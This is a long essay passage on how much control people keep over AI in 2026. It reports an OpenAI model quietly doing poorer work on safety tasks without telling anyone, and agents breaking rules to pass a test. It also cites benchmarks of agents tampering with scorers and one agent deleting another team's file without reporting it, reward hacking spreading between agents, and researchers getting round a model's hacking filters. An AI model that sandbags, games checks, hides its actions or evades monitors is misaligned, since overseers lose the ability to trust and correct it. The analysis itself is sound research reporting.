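The Hugging Face agents broke rules to pass their test, but Astra did less than people had asked and did not tell them. The poorer work coincided with ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitoring. OpenAI says that openly refusing many such tasks would arguably have been right. When an employee quietly does a job badly instead of objecting to it, the manager sees only that the project isn't going well and doesn't know there is a reason to reassign the work or reconsider it.

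Such behaviour is very hard to spot. When a model fails 84% of the items, one more failure does not stand out. A researcher would have to grade about 490 items of each kind, more than anyone grades in a normal week, to have an 80% chance of telling a 10% success rate from a 16% one by the usual statistical standard. OpenAI's monitors also mostly missed the behaviour. The company found that the gap in success rates grew during reinforcement learning, but did not find the exact cause.

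Ellul's account does not easily explain a tool that works less efficiently when the job is morally doubtful, though he would expect its owner to repair it. Competition gives the owner less reason to repair it quickly, because the fault appeared in safety research and did not affect work on capabilities. A company that looked only at its commercial results might never find the fault. OpenAI looked beyond them, and if it now pays for a repair that brings no commercial advantage, that will be modest evidence against the view that competition determines what developers do.

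### How much danger there is

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR reviewed the claim in October and, as its best guess, agreed, mainly because it judged that the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

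This reassurance is weak because it rests on the models' limited abilities, and those abilities will improve, so safeguards are still needed. METR's judgement also concerns catastrophe, so it is consistent with many smaller incidents like those of the summer.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, is far more worried. Forbes Australia reports that he told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He fears that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. That fairly describes what went wrong before the Hugging Face attack. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident was a major warning shot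 that "might be the last one we get".

A sceptic can accept all these facts and still doubt the forecast of a takeover. The agents were trying to pass a test, and investigators found no plan beyond that. The agents also did this badly, spending days trying to deceive a check that nobody had installed. Activity on the message board fell sharply once many of the agents' runs had ended. A takeover would require more, including agents that keep a goal from one task to the next and can prevent people from switching them off. Every incident also depended on human mistakes that a careful organisation could have avoided.

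The last of these arguments is the least convincing, because careful organisations are rare and several of the richest companies in the world made the same mistakes. The argument about missing steps is stronger. It gives a good reason to doubt Christiano's figure of three years, but not to ignore the problem he describes, which developers can already study in their own records. Developers also seem able to reduce the problem, since cheating rates now differ widely between companies' models. It is harder to tell whether a model that seems to cheat less has stopped cheating or has become better at hiding it. In Astra's case, OpenAI's staff noticed the poorer work, but the monitors the company had built for such problems mostly failed to detect it.

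## Do people give up control willingly, and can they take it back?

OpenAI never meant its agents to break into another company, but in ordinary work people let agents act alone on purpose, because approving every step is tedious. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, used to ask users for approval before each action by default. Anthropic has published figures on how they answered, which are some of the best evidence of how people hand over control, though they come from the company that sells the agent.

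### Approving and interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time, while those with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

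Anthropic thinks that people change how they supervise. A beginner who approves each step rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, however, says that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions are fair, because in a session of twenty turns, interruptions rise from one to roughly two, which is nearly double but still not many.

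The figures are for groups, so the people who approve everything may not be the ones who interrupt. The approval figures also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and anyone who reached 750 sessions by February must have averaged about five a day. Programmers who distrusted the agent probably stopped using it long before that, so some of the apparent growth in trust may only reflect who stayed. Users also interrupt for reasons other than to correct the agent. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and sometimes the user had enough help to carry on alone.

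The agent's median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The growth didn't jump when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that people were trusting the agent with more, not only getting a better agent. Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

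People supervise agents less on complex tasks. Among Anthropic's business customers, a person was involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and in 67% on complex ones. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared to be irreversible. That is reassuring about single actions, but a firm that can undo everything its agent did may still be unable to manage without it.

By August 2026 Anthropic had concluded that approvals were often a formality. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to carry out a single action. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the company also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, showed them one request to run an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about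 5% after fifty or more requests. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user, but this does not explain why they refused less often as the session went on.

An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, compared with 14% for human review, and on 14 August Anthropic began making the check the default for most subscribers. This fits Ellul's account of technology, because once the two methods had been measured, there seemed to be nothing left to decide. People gave up control they had been exercising badly, and they are probably safer for it. A quarter of sessions were already starting with the permission checks switched off.

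Still, "willingly" overstates how much users choose when a default changes. They can go back to approving each action by pressing two keys, but many people never change a default, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that work longer without stopping.

When the agent showed users a plan for the whole job, however, they rejected it 39% of the time. Programmers who reject that many plans are still directing the work, even though the 97% approval rate looks like Winner's "nominal presence". They leave the details to the agent but choose the overall approach.

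### Programmers who would rather not work without AI

METR (2026) discovered by accident how attached programmers had become to AI. In an experiment in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. In August, METR began a second experiment with newer tools. Fifty-seven developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

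This time, some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Another said that working without it was "like trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber.

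The results became hard to interpret. Developers who had also taken part in the first experiment now finished about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, but both margins of error included no effect. METR thinks the real gain was probably larger, because the most enthusiastic users and the most suitable tasks were missing.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it thinks this contributed to the refusals. Somebody who refuses to work without AI for $50 an hour might well do it for $150. So the experiment shows that many programmers strongly prefer to use AI and would lose something if it were taken away, but it does not show that they can no longer work without it. The problem also affected only a minority of developers and tasks.

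The first experiment creates a small difficulty for Ellul, who thought that people adopt whichever method they have measured to be the most efficient. These developers liked a method that was slowing them down, and one of them told METR, "I really like using AI!" They thought it was faster, which Ellul could accept, but they may also have found it more pleasant.

There is still a loss of control here, though none of the developers would notice it. To find out what AI contributes, researchers need people who will work without it. If nobody will, a firm can no longer tell whether its tools are worth the money, much as the claims firm could not count wrongful refusals after dismissing its clerks. Programming may be close to that point. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, half a normal working week.

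### Disempowerment in ordinary conversations

Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a partner can't test the answer the way a programmer can test code by running it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that people were losing control of their decisions in such conversations. They studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

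They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Suppose a man wants to comment on a plan to clear a forest. An AI might convince him that the forest is only scrub, or press him into ranking jobs above wildlife when he doesn't really see it that way. Or he might be short of time and let it draft a comment that misstates his view. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so a sailor who has forgotten how to steer by the stars but owns a GPS receiver is no more disempowered than before.

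A conversation seldom reveals what somebody truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Its ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, which is a fairly forgiving standard with only four levels.

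Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might seriously distort somebody's beliefs, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In a typical example, the AI told a user that ordinary events proved a conspiracy against them. At that rate, 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those about software, the most common use.

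The researchers also looked for evidence that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, people appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or lost money over it. In 0.018%, they had done something they then regretted, typically sending a message the AI had written, and some said afterwards, "It wasn't me." These rates are probably too low, because many people who regret following a chatbot's advice will not tell it so.

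Users' ratings suggest that they give up this kind of control quite happily. Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up, as were those in which users had adopted false beliefs. Approval was well below average only when users had acted or made judgments against their own values, and many of these users had said they regretted it.

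The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. Still, a company that trained its models only to please users would have some reason to worry. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, which developers use during training to predict which answers people will like. Choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed how often answers were disempowering. So they found no sign that training steadily makes the problem worse, but also nothing in the preference model that would correct it. The share of rated conversations with disempowering potential rose during 2025, which may be because different people were giving ratings or because users had become more willing to confide in an AI.

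In the main sample, the researchers found no case in which somebody had actually come to make value judgements that were not their own. This gives critics of Winner almost no evidence against reverse adaptation, because the method relies on people expressing regret, and someone whose standards have changed has nothing to regret. The partners of the accounting firm, for example, came to value replies per hour, so they would have given their agent a thumbs-up.

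### What mathematicians want

Mathematicians have left an unusually good record of what they wanted before AI could do their work, and they are now arguing about it in public. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Three days later, Tao (2026) published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a protest signed by him and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Howlett notes in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier.

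The medallists write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of progress because it required new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years simplifying those ideas, until a student could learn them from a textbook. If a machine produces the proof, the problem is solved, but people may have learned nothing. The medallists fear that companies racing to solve problems as a benchmark will undermine the understanding that solving problems was supposed to measure.

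This is close to Winner's description of ends adjusting to means, except that the people concerned noticed and objected. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) gives one author's count of more than 7,200 signatories by 16 September. The mathematicians had not handed over their work willingly either, as companies took up the problems without needing anyone's permission.

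The other author, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies that mathematicians' idea of understanding has always changed with their methods. They already rely on proofs that no one person can fully absorb, such as the thousands of pages that classify the finite simple groups. He calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury" and points out that nobody misses the days when finding a ship's longitude took great skill. Nguyen is more or less recommending that mathematicians adjust their ends to the new means. But he gives reasons, and if they persuaded people, it would be hard to tell reverse adaptation from an ordinary change of mind.

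OpenAI has been more conciliatory. Ten days after the protest, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that the company would work with an independent group on how to review and communicate its results. In October, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described OpenAI's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and said the company had asked outside experts to organise groups that would try to understand them. This accepts the medallists' main point, that having a proof is not the same as understanding it, but leaves much of the slow work of understanding to mathematicians. OpenAI's model had settled more than 100 long-standing problems by 21 September, and *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* accompanied another large batch of proofs on 6 October. The protest seems to have changed how OpenAI releases its results,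 but there is little sign that it slowed them.

The mathematicians also differ somewhat over the goal they are defending. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees that there is a crisis but objects to the idea that understanding is everybody's primary goal. Some mathematicians want above all to solve problems, and they value understanding because it helps. Gowers counts himself among the many who, according to the letter, might seem to be wrong. For a mathematician who mainly wants to solve problems, AI reaches the goal first rather than replacing it with a proxy.

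M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher and the other contributor to Proofs and Prompts, points out that universities were judging mathematicians by their publications long before AI could prove anything. It would be strange, he writes, to spend decades rewarding output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. If he is right, this is better evidence for Winner than anything OpenAI did. Counting papers began as a way to find good mathematicians, but producing papers became the aim, and AI made the problem obvious by making papers easy to produce.

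Yet after all those years of counting, thousands of people were still ready to defend the older aim. That is hard to reconcile with Ellul's view that people come to judge technical matters only by technical standards. It is weaker evidence against Winner, because signing requires little sacrifice. A young mathematician looking for a job, unlike a Fields medallist, needs another publication and will be competing with people who use AI to write more. The medallists themselves write that the outcome will depend largely on the people who control the technology.

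If mathematicians want to defend understanding, they will probably have to change what they reward. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes giving academic credit for a new and compelling explanation, similar to the credit for proving an open problem. Explanations would then be a new proxy for understanding, and machines may learn to produce them too. But suppose that in 2030 a department passes over a candidate with ten AI-assisted theorems and hires one who made a single machine proof understandable to students. If many departments did that, and kept doing it when their rankings suffered, we could say that mathematicians had held on to their own goals rather than letting the available tools set them.

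### Should people hand decisions to AI?

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued about whether people should deliberately give up control. Axios reported on 25 November, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke in favor of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

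Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic added that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction is sensible, but giving AI many tasks can amount to something like letting it govern. If every claims firm leaves its agent unchecked, no person in the industry decides whose claims to pay, even though nobody chose to let AI govern insurance.

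Whether people can take a decision back matters more than whether they gave it up willingly. Many parliaments have handed the very large power of setting interest rates to a central bank, and they can still reclaim it by passing a law. A family that lets a car do the driving has handed over much less, but if the children never learn to drive and the next car has no steering wheel, the family cannot take back control just by changing their minds. Wang and Altman's remarks do not address this either. All three companies sell AI that takes over people's work, and an executive gives up nothing by saying that humans should stay in charge.

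### Telling delegation from dependence

Delegating a job to an agent differs from depending on the agent in that a person who delegates can still take the job back without too much difficulty or loss, and soon enough for it to matter. The agent does the work in both cases, so the two may look identical from day to day, and researchers can't distinguish them by measuring hours of use or approval rates.

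Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, explains why a firm might not notice that it has gone from delegating work to an agent to depending on it. The agent's output looks like a skilled employee's work, so managers conclude that they have replaced the skill. They hire fewer beginners, and the people who know why the system works as it does gradually leave. Managers see no problem until something unusual breaks. Rohde calls the result "capability debt", by analogy with shortcuts in software that somebody has to repair later. The argument is plausible, but he offers no new data and relies on studies of AI coding tools that are already rather old.

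Testing whether people can take back work they have handed to AI requires taking the AI away for a while. Researchers could time programmers on a set of repairs before they start using agents, and again without agents a year later. Suppose a repair that once took four hours now takes six. If the programmers return to four hours after two weeks of practice, they were only rusty, and their employer could take the work back. If they still need six hours after three months, the firm has lost skills it cannot easily recover. A comparison group that never used agents would show whether the repairs had become harder. METR is considering experiments with fixed tasks for its own purposes, and repeating them every year would provide much of this evidence. A long outage at an AI company would be a cruder test, but it would let anyone see which work stopped.

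Tests of experienced people could still be misleading. The developers in METR's experiment typically had ten years of experience, so they had learned to program before agents existed. A profession can lose a skill that none of its members forget, if those who have it retire and newcomers never learn it. So the most informative results would come from programmers who started work after 2025. If they cannot do the repairs at all, their employers can take the work back only while the older staff remain.

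The skills that matter most for control are the ones people need to judge the agent's work and decide whether to keep using it. Some other skills can be lost without mattering, as the sailor with the GPS receiver shows. A programmer who has forgotten how to write a sorting routine but can still spot a bad plan remains in charge. Users reject 39% of plans, and that share is therefore worth tracking, though a fall could mean either that the plans had improved or that users had stopped reading them. Anthropic could find out which by repeating its experiment with plans instead of commands, inserting a seriously flawed plan and checking whether people who have used agents for years still reject it.

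## Has competition produced one kind of AI or several?

Claude Code's users can reject a plan because Anthropic designed the agent to show them one. Another company could sell an agent that shows nothing until the job is done, or software that answers questions and never acts. Barnett and colleagues expect people to develop much the same technologies "in roughly the same way" whatever anyone decides. That leaves little room for such choices, though how little depends on how much variation "roughly" allows.

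### Similar abilities

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in the United States, and Moonshot and Z.ai in China, all offer models that write code, use tools and work through long tasks. The less advanced developers are not far behind the leaders. The best evidence for this comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between each major open model's release and the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November with a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. The gap shows no clear trend, since Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out and the Chinese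 model DeepSeek-R1 was 130.

Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, reports a gap of six to seven months in hacking skills. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months where the questions are public, but eight to ten months where they are private. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or its questions can end up in the training data, so Raschka's figure probably understates the gap. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

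Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task a model can complete. It estimates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But according to more recent reporting, the length doubles every 3.6 months for the best models, and at that rate open models would slowly fall further behind.

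Even ten months is a short lead, which is good evidence that rivals can copy one another quickly. It is weaker evidence that AI had to take this form, because the developers, like Bell and Gray, did not work in isolation. Moonshot's engineers read the same research as OpenAI's and aim at the same benchmarks. They all build on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Drago points out that publishing it was not the most profitable thing Google could have done, and that OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors expected no return. Perhaps someone else would have found the same design a few years later, but we can't tell that from the resemblance between today's models.

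### How often agents cheat

Models with similar abilities can behave very differently. Gray Swan, a safety-testing company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures, among other things, how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks by tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary they should have respected. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

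| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
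| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan tested 20 models on 25 scenarios in 11 environments, repeated each variant five times and averaged the results over the scenarios. One scenario can therefore move a model's score by up to four percentage points. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 could come from a single scenario in which Fable usually cheats, and the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to come from one scenario, because Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 to average 62.8%.

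The size of the contrast also depends on whether one counts cheating or honest runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 78 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, but a customer comparing honest runs would see 99.2% for Astra and 37.2% for Gemini, a ratio of less than three to one.

Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, and it pays for the public tests itself. But it also sells private tests to AI developers, and in 2024 its co-founder Zico Kolter joined the board of OpenAI, which leads the ranking.

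The companies rank differently on other tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported in July that every model the UK's AI Security Institute tested in hacking exercises had tried to cheat. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The institute treats such figures as lower bounds because the AI monitor that reads the records may miss some cases.

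Google did best on a Gray Swan test of how well agents resist hidden instructions in the material they read. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in 2.3% of cases, compared with 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Google's models thus appear at both ends of Gray Swan's results, and Anthropic's Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as its Opus 5.5. How a model was trained seems to matter more than the character of the company that made it.

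The people who use a model can also change its behaviour. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an experiment at the security company Dreadnode with 22 models and 23 hacking exercises. A strict warning against cheating cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when told not to.

Other agents can have the opposite effect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Most agents that rarely cheated alone did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% did if the teammate's cheat had passed the check. Most copied the cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A company that buys the most honest model may therefore still find it cheating when it works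 alongside a supplier's less honest one.

### Moonshot and Microsoft

Moonshot deliberately made Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking by removing hacking material from its training texts and practice tasks, while trying to keep its general programming skills. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that the model scored 81% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software weaknesses, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without these cuts. Moonshot said it did not want to publish an open model that would extend the limits of what AI can do in this field.

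Moonshot gave up 9.5 points when it cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, which a developer concerned only with its ranking would not have done. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the previous model's score as 33%. The new model gained 48 points when it could have gained 57.5, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement. It is also unclear how freely Moonshot made this choice, since China had proposed export controls on AI hacking tools the week before.

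Moonshot's method suits open models better than the usual one of training a model to refuse dangerous requests, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Adding knowledge that the model never had is harder, though a well-equipped group could probably do it. Another developer may also publish an open model with the missing skills before long, if Barry's estimate of six or seven months is right.

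In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model that can't do a job within the rules has to fail. OpenAI's agent had learned to do nearly the opposite. When it couldn't open the spreadsheet files, it tried to break into a service.

Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, regards the company's code of conduct as a constitution of sorts for future models. The code is still a 37-page draft. According to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026), Microsoft intends it to guide development from 2027, so nobody can yet check whether models trained on it behave differently. The code does not cover the OpenAI and Anthropic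 models that Microsoft also offers its customers.

### AI that does not act

Moonshot and Microsoft still want to build agents. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, instead wants to build a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own, which he and his colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part of it would form theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would treat the sentence "this medicine is safe" as something a person wrote and consider possible explanations for it, such as that the medicine is safe or that the writer is selling it.

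In June 2025 Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea of a Scientist AI, with about $30 million from donors. The big cloud companies are spending that much on buildings and equipment roughly every twenty minutes this year. Because donors fund LawZero, its survival does not show that a Scientist AI could compete with agents for customers.

A good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. If it can estimate the result of each possible action, a programmer can write a loop that picks the action most likely to finish the job, carries it out and repeats. LawZero could decline to add the loop, but a rival with an equally good predictor would have strong commercial reasons to add it.

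Bengio and his colleagues also suggest using a Scientist AI to supervise agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm, and other software would block the action if that probability was too high. Competition is less of an obstacle here, because firms that run agents want to prevent expensive mistakes. Claude Code already checks commands automatically in a similar way, although the check does not follow Bengio's design. AI that never acts by itself may therefore remain in use as a useful component of agents, though it would be far from replacing them.

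AI that only makes predictions can also survive on its own where people don't need it to act on those predictions. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, for example, began running an AI forecasting model alongside its older one in February 2025.

The prospects are worse for products that help people with work an agent could do. GitHub's Copilot started in 2021 by suggesting a programmer's next few lines of code, and GitHub later added an agent that takes on whole tasks. In August 2026, Claude Code stopped requiring most subscribers to approve each action. Both changes fit Barnett and colleagues' prediction that AI will assist workers only while its abilities are limited.

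An agent can displace an AI assistant by becoming more reliable, even if the assistant works as well as before. Suppose a translator with an AI assistant charges £60 for a contract and makes no mistakes. An agent charges £5 but gets one contract in fifty wrong, and each error costs the client £5,000. The agent costs the client £105 per contract on average, so the translator keeps the work. If the agent improves to one error in 500, its average cost falls to £15. The translator then loses the work, and the assistant loses its user.

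Drago expects a market among workers who want to keep their jobs. He calls this kind of market a "countermarket", in which the harm done by one product creates demand for another, much as McDonald's helps to sell Ozempic. But the client, not the translator, chooses between her and the agent, and he is comparing £60 with £15.

Drago also argues that the industry depends on a few very talented people. Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars, he writes, and when the researcher declined, it reportedly had to add half a billion more to win him over. People in such demand could insist on building assistants instead of agents. But this researcher accepted, most of the others also work for companies that build agents, and their leverage will shrink as agents do more of the research.

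### Will the differences last?

Competition has pushed developers to build agents with similar abilities, but so far it has left them free to differ in how those agents behave. Dafoe's theory explains this best, because it predicts strong selection for whatever wins customers and more room for choice elsewhere. Customers quickly notice if an agent can't write a program, but until recently they had no easy way to compare how often agents cheat, so a developer that neglected the problem lost little business.

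The table would be harder for Ellul to explain, because an agent that cheats in most of its runs is hardly the most efficient method. He could answer that Google is correcting the fault, since its Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%. Pinch and Bijker would expect a young technology to take several forms while people still disagree about what it is for, and Moonshot's and Microsoft's choices fit that. Their theory doesn't by itself predict that rivals will stay within months of each other, but it could explain this if the shared benchmarks are, like the bicycle races, a test that most of the groups have accepted.

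If Dafoe is right, some of the differences may disappear now that customers can see them. Kolter told TechCrunch he hopes for a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety as well as ability. Competition would then produce more honest agents, and losing the variety would do no harm. But developers would be competing for good scores, and Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is already hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to game such tests. Keeping the scenarios private helps, but a model could still behave well only when it seems to be under test.

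Customers also have less reason to leave a supplier whose agent harms somebody else. A firm will change supplier if an agent deletes the firm's files, but the file in Gray Swan's example belonged to another team, and the agent did free up the space. Moonshot's decision mainly protects strangers, who are not paying for it. Moonshot will have a reason to put the hacking material back if other developers win customers by publishing stronger hacking models. Barnett and colleagues will have underestimated how much choice a competitive market allows if Moonshot still leaves the material out of its next few models without being legally required to, and remains among the leading open-weight developers.

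## Can companies and governments stop or redirect AI?

Moonshot can put the hacking material back into its next model whenever it likes. Governments and companies made several firmer attempts to restrain AI in 2026, with different targets. A government can take one model off the market, as a regulator recalls a car. It can make developers build and test all their models differently, as safety laws did with carmakers. Or it can try to slow the whole field, which is much harder and has no good parallel in the car industry.

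### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees, from using its two newest models. The company had no reliable way to tell its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the order the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

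Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had been out for three days, were the same model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had filters against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to selected security partners. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had got round Fable's filters and made it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited one. David Sacks, a former chief White House adviser on AI, said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described the weakness as narrow and complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

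Anthropic then tried the same task on other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all of them could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic was defending itself, so this is not neutral evidence. But if that ability was the danger, it made little sense to act against only one company, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict the others. The government was also already fighting Anthropic in court over a Pentagon blacklisting. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision "entirely arbitrary" and says it was hard to tell a safety measure from an attempt to crush a disliked company.

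The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable four days later. Fable returned on 1 July, after 19 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, although it also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models. Fable had not needed anyone's approval three weeks earlier, but Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, now wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it and to "strengthen America's lead", as quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*.

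The department could act so quickly because it used a type of letter that imposes a licence requirement on one company without public consultation. It is doubtful that the law allows the letter to be used this way. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who uses a model online receives only its answers, not the model, and that the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department had also cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but applied the order to foreigners from every country. A company sued on 23 June, and a week later the government lifted the controls. The episode shows that the US government can shut off a leading model in an evening, but it remains unclear whether the government could keep one off for a year if the developer fought back.

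### Approval without a licensing law

Ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump had signed a much milder executive order. It called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine the most advanced models before release, and it explicitly created no licensing requirement. He had planned to sign it in May at a ceremony with technology executives. Lawfare reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders. The loudest objection was that reviews would slow American developers in the race with China. The version he signed cut the government's early access from 90 days to at most 30.

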